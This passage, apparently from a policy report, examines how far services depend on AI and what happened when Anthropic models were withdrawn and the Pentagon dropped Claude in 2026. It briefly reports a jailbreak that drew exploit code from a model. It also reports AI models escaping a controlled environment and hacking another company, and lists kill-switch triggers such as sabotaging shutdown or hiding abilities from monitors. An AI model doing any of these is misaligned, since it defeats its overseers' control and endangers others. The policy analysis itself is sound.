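A shutdown that took AI away from both attackers and defenders would ease this pressure. But if it reached only the big companies' models, attackers would still have the models they had already downloaded, while many defenders would lose theirs. Security teams could then end up worse off than before anybody had AI. This is probably the most convincing version of the dependence argument in any sector today, and it applies far more to partial shutdowns than to complete ones.

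### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages at large technology companies are limited evidence of how much services rely on AI, because they usually take down ordinary software too. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted apps and websites around the world, including those of British banks, for about 15 hours. Services running in Amazon's other regions mostly kept working. On 18 November a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, and for about three hours many people could not reach ChatGPT and many other sites. The AI model behind ChatGPT had not failed; the file belonged to an older machine-learning system that tells human visitors from bots.

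A more alarming series of failures came in November 2026.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | departures across the United States, for over four hours | a fault in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | some transactions delayed | a software bug |
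| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | an internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | an internal network for classified messages | maintenance, or security fixes |

Nobody found that AI was a common cause of the outages, though some people suspected it. The government said there was "zero" sign that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. Grantham-Philips and colleagues did find one indirect link. AI had helped to find the flaws that the PHP fixes repaired, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after technicians installed those fixes.

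The flights stopped because of a fault in an ordinary network, and similar networks could fail with or without AI. Microsoft's customers lost Copilot and email together, so their difficulties that day don't show how much they needed Copilot. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a better test because everything else kept running.

### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

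People who would have to take over if an AI system failed can lose their skills while it is working well, because they get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software marks possible growths on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

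*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, called this an early signal and found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill. Patients were not randomly assigned, and those who came in the later months may simply have had fewer adenomas.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or larger.

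| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were also older, and older people have more polyps. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors' results at any point.

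When a doctor stops using AI, the drop in performance has two parts:

$$p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{after}} = (p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{before}}) + (p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}})$$

Here each *p* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a growth. The first bracket is the AI's help, and losing it only returns patients to the care they had before. The second bracket is lost skill, which leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software. The Polish study estimates this loss of skill at 6 percentage points, and the Norwegian study estimates it at about zero.

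Both results may be right. A decline that affected only growths smaller than 5 millimetres would not appear in the Norwegian figures. The Norwegian study also had few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, and may have been less alert without it than doctors who knew it had been permanently removed.

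Even on the Polish figures, the doctors found adenomas about four-fifths as often as before, so their examinations without AI were worse but still well worth doing. Neither study covers doctors who learned with AI from the start. Such doctors may have no older skill to return to, like the Irish hospital staff who had never worked on paper. Vaidya reports that doctors worry about AI's effect on newer colleagues.

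### From a useful tool to a necessity

On this evidence, none of these sectors as a whole yet needs general AI models to provide its services, though individual organisations may rely on them more. The ratings for power grids and emergency calls are guesses.

| Sector | Older machine learning | General AI models | What would make general models a condition of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | productivity tool | productivity tool for many doctors | too few staff to see patients at the old speed, or doctors who never learned to work without AI |
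| Power grids | productivity tool | convenience | live control by AI, with no engineers ready to take over |
| Banks and payments | close to a condition of service for fraud checks | productivity tool | agents that approve payments, or fraud filters rebuilt on general models |
| Emergency calls | convenience or productivity tool | convenience or productivity tool | AI that answers calls after the centre has cut its staff |
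| Software and cyber defence | productivity tool | productivity tool, and nearer to a condition of service for defence | attackers who keep their AI when defenders lose theirs |

A sector moves up this scale when managers remove the alternative to AI, usually to save money, and not just because models improve. A hospital could use an excellent diagnostic model for every patient and still be able to stop if it kept enough doctors who could do the work. A sector can also come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. For example, managers leave a vacancy unfilled because the remaining staff can cope with the software's help, and within a few years the job has been forgotten.

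Rules can have the same effect. If a regulator required an AI check on every scan, a hospital that lost its AI would have to stop scanning or break the rule, even if its radiologists could read the images without it. Lawmakers could avoid this by adding an exception for outages.

These changes are hard to see in the usual surveys. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), based on interviews with 3,503 businesses, has headings on how often they use AI, how important they think it is and how they oversee it, but none on what they would do if it stopped. A hospital or bank could find out by switching off its general models for three days and recording how much of its normal service it delivered, with a way to restore the models if patients or customers were in danger.

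## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models from all users. The withdrawal was a rollback, because older models stayed in use, but it happened as fast as an emergency shutdown.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find software flaws before criminals do.

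| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | released to the public | released to selected cyber defenders |
| 12 June | off for everyone | off for everyone |
| 26 June | still off | cleared for more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | controls lifted | controls lifted |
| 1 July | returning worldwide | available to approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

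### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. These normally require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad, and can also cover sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

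The withdrawal was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that older and rival models could do the same. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but some outside experts agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, as saying that they involved prompts meant for defensive work. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

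The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Ireland's health service similarly had to disconnect its whole network.

An AI company can block some users and keep serving others only if it has the information needed to tell them apart. Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account, but not the citizenship of that organisation's employees. An order that listed permitted organisations would have been much easier to apply without blocking other users. The withdrawal affected even the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may still have been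 able to use earlier versions.

### How long the cut took

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening the programmer Simon Willison used a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, as he describes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. and failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Other users may have lost access a little earlier or later. Ireland's health service took about as long to switch off its systems.

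Anthropic also needed other companies to act, because they sold access to its models. Amazon's cloud business told customers in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to remove both models for all users in all regions.

The government could move quickly partly because very few officials had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). The order's legal basis was less certain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had said that such remote access is not an export. A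 bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

A customer challenged the order in court, but not until 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A shutdown that lasts a few weeks may end before a judge can decide whether it was legal.

### What people used instead

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison received told him to use one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Some cyber defenders also kept access to Mythos Preview, the version Project Glasswing had offered since April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two of them, the network equipment maker Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep access.

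Developers and researchers who had been trying out Fable 5 went back to earlier Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web, which called the step down significant for people who code a lot. There are no reliable figures on how many people moved to a rival. Governments considered switching too. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences.

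The loudest complaints came from security experts. Within four days, nearly 150 of them had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and that the halt left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of AI.

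But the signatories also argued that other models had the same abilities, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. To the extent that this is true, the defenders lost less. Both complaints may be partly right, since the flaws in Amazon's report were simple and Mythos 5 may have been much better than its rivals at finding difficult ones.

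The most dramatic claim of harm came from Legion, which went to court. It makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it had lost the tool at the centre of its development. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion's competitors had lost it too. Legion also had a reason to call its losses irreparable, because courts look for that kind of harm when asked to block an order.

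Reports of serious disruption are scarce. The press described interrupted security tests, slower coding and annoyed executives, but did not report that any hospital, bank or power company had to reduce its service. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official, expected "some frustration". However, harm to cyber defence could easily go unnoticed. If criminals exploited a flaw in October that Mythos 5 would have found in June, people would probably not blame the withdrawal.

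The lack of disruption is also weak evidence because the models were so new. Suppose a programmer completes ten tasks a day with an older model and twelve with Fable 5 (the figures are invented). If twelve counts as normal, a programmer without Fable 5 loses about 17% of normal output each day, or 300 percent-days over 18 days, but there is no loss if ten counts as normal, as it did on 8 June. Zero is the more realistic figure here because almost no employer could have cut staff or promised customers faster work after only three days with the new model, though 300 might be more realistic after three years.

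The case is therefore evidence only that customers can manage without one company's newest models for less than three weeks when nearly equivalent ones are available. If the government had withdrawn every company's advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the case would have revealed much more about dependence on such models.

### Who got Mythos 5 back first

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter did not lift the controls on Fable 5.

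Officials seemed to put critical users first, as they do after storms. They could also revise the list, as in Ukraine. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to do so at any time.

The same order of return would make sense if officials cared only about security. The first letter was about the risk that foreign intelligence services would obtain the models, and vetted American organisations were probably the users least likely to pass them on. According to Semafor, US officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. In the second letter, Lutnick justified the exemption by saying that suitable safeguards were now in place for "trusted partners" to use the model. The passages journalists quoted do not mention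 any service failing without it.

The two explanations make different predictions about foreign cyber defenders, who may need Mythos 5 as badly as American ones do but would probably seem riskier to officials in Washington. Foreign defenders did not get the early exemption. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been due to join Project Glasswing, but learned after the first order that it would not get access. On 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the public worldwide would have Fable 5 the next day, it was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners.

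The opposite test is whether American companies with no urgent need for Mythos 5 were allowed to use it. The list of approved companies included many of the 500 largest US companies by revenue, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Many large companies run banks, power stations or telephone networks, so this does not show that the list went beyond critical infrastructure. The public would need the names to judge, and Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which companies were on the list.

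Security risk therefore seems to explain who was left out better than need does. Need may still have influenced which low-risk users were exempted first. But the exempted organisations had already gone two weeks without Mythos 5. A hospital without electricity cannot wait that long, and if officials had believed that power or water supplies would fail without the model, they would presumably have acted within days.

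Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could vet a hundred organisations, but not the public. An exemption limited to named users can be safer than a general release of a better-protected model.

### What the government got in return

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers more access to important new models and their safeguards before release, with staff and computing power to help them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the government kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances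 changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding, so the restored model was slightly less useful. Moussouris had predicted during the dispute that any fix would have this effect.

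The classifier gave officials something to check, as the leak tests did in Kobe, but it addressed one known technique, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to make any model immune to every jailbreak. If the worry had been that the model pursued its own goals, a classifier that filters users' requests would not have resolved it.

According to the dependence argument, a government will soon reverse a shutdown, and this one lasted less than 19 days. The government was under pressure to reverse it. Security experts, customers and allied governments complained, and Anthropic, already on poor terms with Washington because of its dispute with the Pentagon, wanted its best products back on sale. The government could also point to a fix and a list of commitments. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the fix persuaded officials or gave them a respectable way to back down.

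The people pressing for the models' return mostly warned about weaker cyber defences, lost business and a threat to America's lead in AI, and did not say that essential services had stopped. This fits Newman's point about stop buttons, that the people who lose something will fight back, better than the claim that society could not function without the models.

The quick reversal may also have changed how customers prepare for the next withdrawal. In August, US senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers, infrastructure operators and allies would plan around the risk of losing American models without notice. A hospital might respond by keeping a second supplier's model ready, which would make a future rollback of one company's models easier to manage. Or it might download a Chinese open model. Fortune put DeepSeek's V4 roughly level with American models released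 in February and March 2026, so the hospital would be only a few months behind. No order to an American company could switch off this fallback, even if the Chinese model turned out to be the dangerous one.

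## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 had been out for three days, so customers had built very little on them. The US military's removal of Claude is a harder test of whether AI could be shut down, because the military had built Claude into the software it uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. In February 2026 the government ordered the military to stop using Claude. The military took just over seven months to do so, partly during a war with Iran, and replaced Claude with other companies' AI models.

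### An immediate ban with a six-month exception

The dispute was about contract terms. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use AI models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic considered such surveillance a violation of Americans' rights and thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon said it planned neither use, but that a private company should not restrict lawful military decisions.

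On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but announced a six-month phase-out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic would still serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) described this as time for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider, so the plan from the start was to replace Claude rather than do without AI.

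| Date in 2026 | Stage of the removal |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's order, with a six-month phase-out |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 17 March | the Pentagon's AI chief expects to need over a month just to start moving |
| about 1 May | OpenAI and xAI models in use and under comparison with the old ones |
| 8 June | tests of replacements on classified systems reportedly still under way |
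| end of August | target date missed |
| 10 September | about 90% moved, according to the Pentagon |
| early October | the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The military therefore had a temporary exemption to keep using a product that its own leaders had just called a danger to national security. This makes more sense given that the government objected to Anthropic's conditions, and nobody in it was claiming that Claude might soon do something catastrophic. The government had little to lose by using Claude for another six months. The decision would have been much harder for officials who feared the model itself.

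### Claude in the Iran war

The military kept using Claude in combat operations after the order, according to a CBS News report from the first week of March cited by Ticong (2026) in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps commanders find and rank targets. According to McNamee's summary, sources told the Washington Post that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was phased in.

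Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that the military would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools it was using in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Some parts of the military moved faster. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven. The decision may have been easy if the Marines had built little on Claude. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that several defence contractors had also begun to switch suppliers while the Pentagon was still running Claude on its classified systems.

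The president had told agencies to stop using Claude at once, but the organisation that had built the most on Claude did not. This supports the dependence argument as it applies to an emergency shutdown. However, the government never tried to switch Claude off overnight, so nobody knows how badly operations would have suffered.

### Why it took seven months

The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude from the beginning, but most were not yet cleared for the classified networks where it needed them. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had all received Pentagon contracts of roughly the same size as Anthropic's, about $200 million, according to WBUR (2026). But Claude was the first model the Pentagon had cleared for classified networks, and xAI became the second company to get that approval in the same week as Trump's order. When Japan closed its reactors, by contrast, its idle gas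 plants were already connected to the grid.

In March, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had described the moment when defence leaders realised how much they relied on Anthropic and what losing it would mean. In September, Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If the only model had been another company's and had fallen behind, the military would have been stuck with it too.

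The second obstacle was the work people had built around Claude. The most detailed account is a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026). Maven contained many prompts (standing instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Other developers expected to lose the AI agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

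Scientific American pointed out that staff who had spent months with Claude had also learned which mistakes to watch for. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so they had to learn this again with a new one.

Replacements also had to pass security checks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon finished in about seven. The Pentagon was hurrying, and Saunders may have had a more complicated kind of replacement in mind, but the gap is a reason to be wary of early estimates from people who know how slow the normal process is. An outside forecast came closer when a guest on PBS guessed in February that rival companies would try to pick up some of the business over six to nine months.

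If these jobs follow one another, the time needed to replace a model is

$$T = A + R + U$$

where A is the time to approve a substitute, R the time to rebuild the software around it, and U the time users need to get used to it. Suppose these take three months, three months and one month (the figures are invented). An organisation that has already approved a second model needs four months instead of seven. If its software also runs on either model, it needs one. In practice the jobs overlap, but the formula shows why having a second contract on file isn't enough. Palantir seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, reports that since the dispute it has put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely.

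### Staff who expected the ban to end

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors were wondering whether to switch fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

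One official said staff were complying with the order because "no one wants to end their career over this". But if a ban might be lifted in three months, a manager who rebuilds everything right away risks doing the work for nothing. People would have the same incentive to wait during an AI rollback they expected to be temporary, and it would be stronger if the government had reversed itself before.

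The courts could have ended the phase-out but did not. Michael said in September that the designation still applied because the federal appeals court in Washington had not suspended it. The court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so staff had less reason to wait.

Deadlines also differed between departments. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described this as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. The Pentagon had at least made contractors find out and report how much they relied on Anthropic, whereas Ireland's health service had to list its own dependencies after its computers were already off.

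### Back to Excel

For a time, some staff did without AI. An official told Reuters that people were doing some of Claude's tasks by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel, such as searching large sets of data. Programmers had relied heavily on Claude Code and were frustrated to lose it, though another senior official said they shouldn't have depended on a single tool.

So a fallback existed for at least some of the work. In the terms used for hospitals and banks, Claude was a productivity tool for these staff, because they could still search the data without it, but more slowly. The accounts are anonymous and contain no measurements, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Several came from contractors and technical staff who preferred Claude and thought the ban was foolish, which gave them a reason to stress the inconvenience. The accounts also date from the first weeks, before most of the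 replacements had arrived.

Planners working without AI probably could not have kept up with the pace of targeting in the Iran war. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar may be overstating the saving. Even if the true saving were a tenth as large, a military that gave up AI would need far more planners than it now has or have to strike far fewer targets.

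### When did Maven stop using Claude?

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The BBC's sources gave a different account, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The article relays the BBC's report that the Pentagon had confirmed it no longer used Anthropic's products. Several sources told the BBC that the military had kept using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran. They said it was used to sort satellite images and drone video and to help identify possible targets, which is the kind of work Maven does.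 A former defence official said that such tools were not plug-and-play and that removing them would be painful.

Other reports don't settle the matter. Around the start of May, Michael said the department had deployed models from xAI and OpenAI and was comparing them with what it had used before (Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) said the Pentagon was still testing the replacements across classified systems. If that report and Michael's statement are both right, Maven must have moved in the summer.

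Both accounts could be partly true. Maven has many users, and Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions off Claude while some units kept older tools that still used it. Michael may also have counted a task as moved once a replacement was available, even if Claude was still running beside it. Irish officials similarly listed applications as restored before staff could log in. Michael had been one of Anthropic's main opponents in the dispute and had a reason to make the removal sound easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to show that the ban had failed.

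The disagreement matters because Maven was probably the hardest system to change. If Michael is right, a military can replace the model inside its targeting software within about five months. If the other account is right, the change takes at least seven months, and senior officials may not know which model their own forces are using. That would be a serious problem in a shutdown meant to stop a dangerous model, because a claim that removal was 90% complete would not be good enough and someone would have to check the remaining 10%.

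### The NSA and Mythos 5

At least one part of the military began using a new Anthropic model after the ban. Anthropic released Mythos 5 more than three months after Trump's order, and some analysts at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had access to it until June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the loss with the supply chain dispute, but the June export controls were also in force, so it is hard to tell how much the older dispute contributed.

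The NSA probably wanted Mythos 5 because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Michael himself had called the earlier Mythos model a "national security moment". Agencies will push hardest for an exemption when the banned supplier has something its rivals lack, as would happen under a ban on the most capable models.

### The models that took over

On 11 October, Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. He named as replacements models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar also said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had an interest in describing the switch as smooth.

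People disagreed about whether the new models were as good as Claude. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both may have been right, because the rival models improved between March and September. A rollback to last year's models would not benefit from such improvements.

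One official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it was worth four hours on government systems. But the official was comparing it with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not yet allow users to build agents or connect AI to their email. Much of the difference was probably due to the platform rather than the change of model.

AI kept doing the work, whatever the difference in quality. The military stopped depending on Claude, but its overall use of AI and dependence on it seem to have grown during the removal. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil at the end of the summer, and another official told Vincent about a new rule that the office's staff could not submit any work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

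The case is good evidence that a large organisation can replace one AI supplier in about seven months, even in wartime and with a poor start, but it is not evidence that a military would give up AI. The Pentagon's new policy of keeping several models will make it easier to drop any one of them, for example if testers find that it is dangerous. The policy will not help if all the models share the same danger, and in that case the staff who once did the work in Excel may have left.

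## What pause, rollback and shutdown proposals would switch off

The Pentagon gave up one company's AI by moving its work to other companies' models. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would go further, but how much they would turn off varies widely. Some would stop companies from building more powerful AI but leave existing services running. Others would let a company or an official shut down a model that hospitals and banks are using. The most extreme would cut off electricity or the internet across whole regions. None of the American bills among them has become law.

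### Stopping the next models

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a worldwide approach. Governments would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders. Later they would use it for a "halt", a coordinated stop to work on the most advanced AI. The paper is a research agenda, not a draft treaty, so governments would still have to agree when to start the halt, whom to exempt and how to end it.

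In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as an outright ban. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

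The effect on a hospital depends on what counts as a precursor. If the ban covered only unreleased models, the hospital would lose nothing on the first day. If Reason's headline is right and the ban covers today's AI, part of the bill is a rollback, and the hospital would have to replace the AI it uses. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by listing the models that may stay in use.

A pause has supporters even among the people who run AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults wanted development paused. Respondents gave up nothing by answering yes, but they wouldn't lose anything they already use under a pause either, so the poll is a better guide to how people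 would react to a pause than to a shutdown.

Stanciuc reports that senators of both parties expected Congress to pass no AI bill soon, and quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Japan similarly closed its reactors only after one of its plants had melted down.

### An order from the homeland security secretary

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is about models already in use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, this was days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

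The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to be able to suspend a single account, end all users' access, or stop the model altogether. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after any of these incidents:

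- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

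The last trigger is very broad, because it includes a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission, even if nobody is hurt. But the incident must already have happened, and events during structured safety tests don't count, however frightening. The jailbreak that led to the June withdrawal probably wouldn't count either.

An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
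2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It also saves the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and notifies users as far as it can.
4. The company confirms that it has complied, and officials check through an audit, an inspection or the system's own records.
5. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
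6. The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that only just qualified would owe fines equal to a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The check in step 4 is also valuable because people still disagree about when the Pentagon's targeting software stopped using Claude.

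The bill has no exemption for hospitals, power companies or other critical services. When writing the general rules in advance, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. In an emergency, the secretary would only have to act proportionately, and users would have no right to a minimum period of warning.

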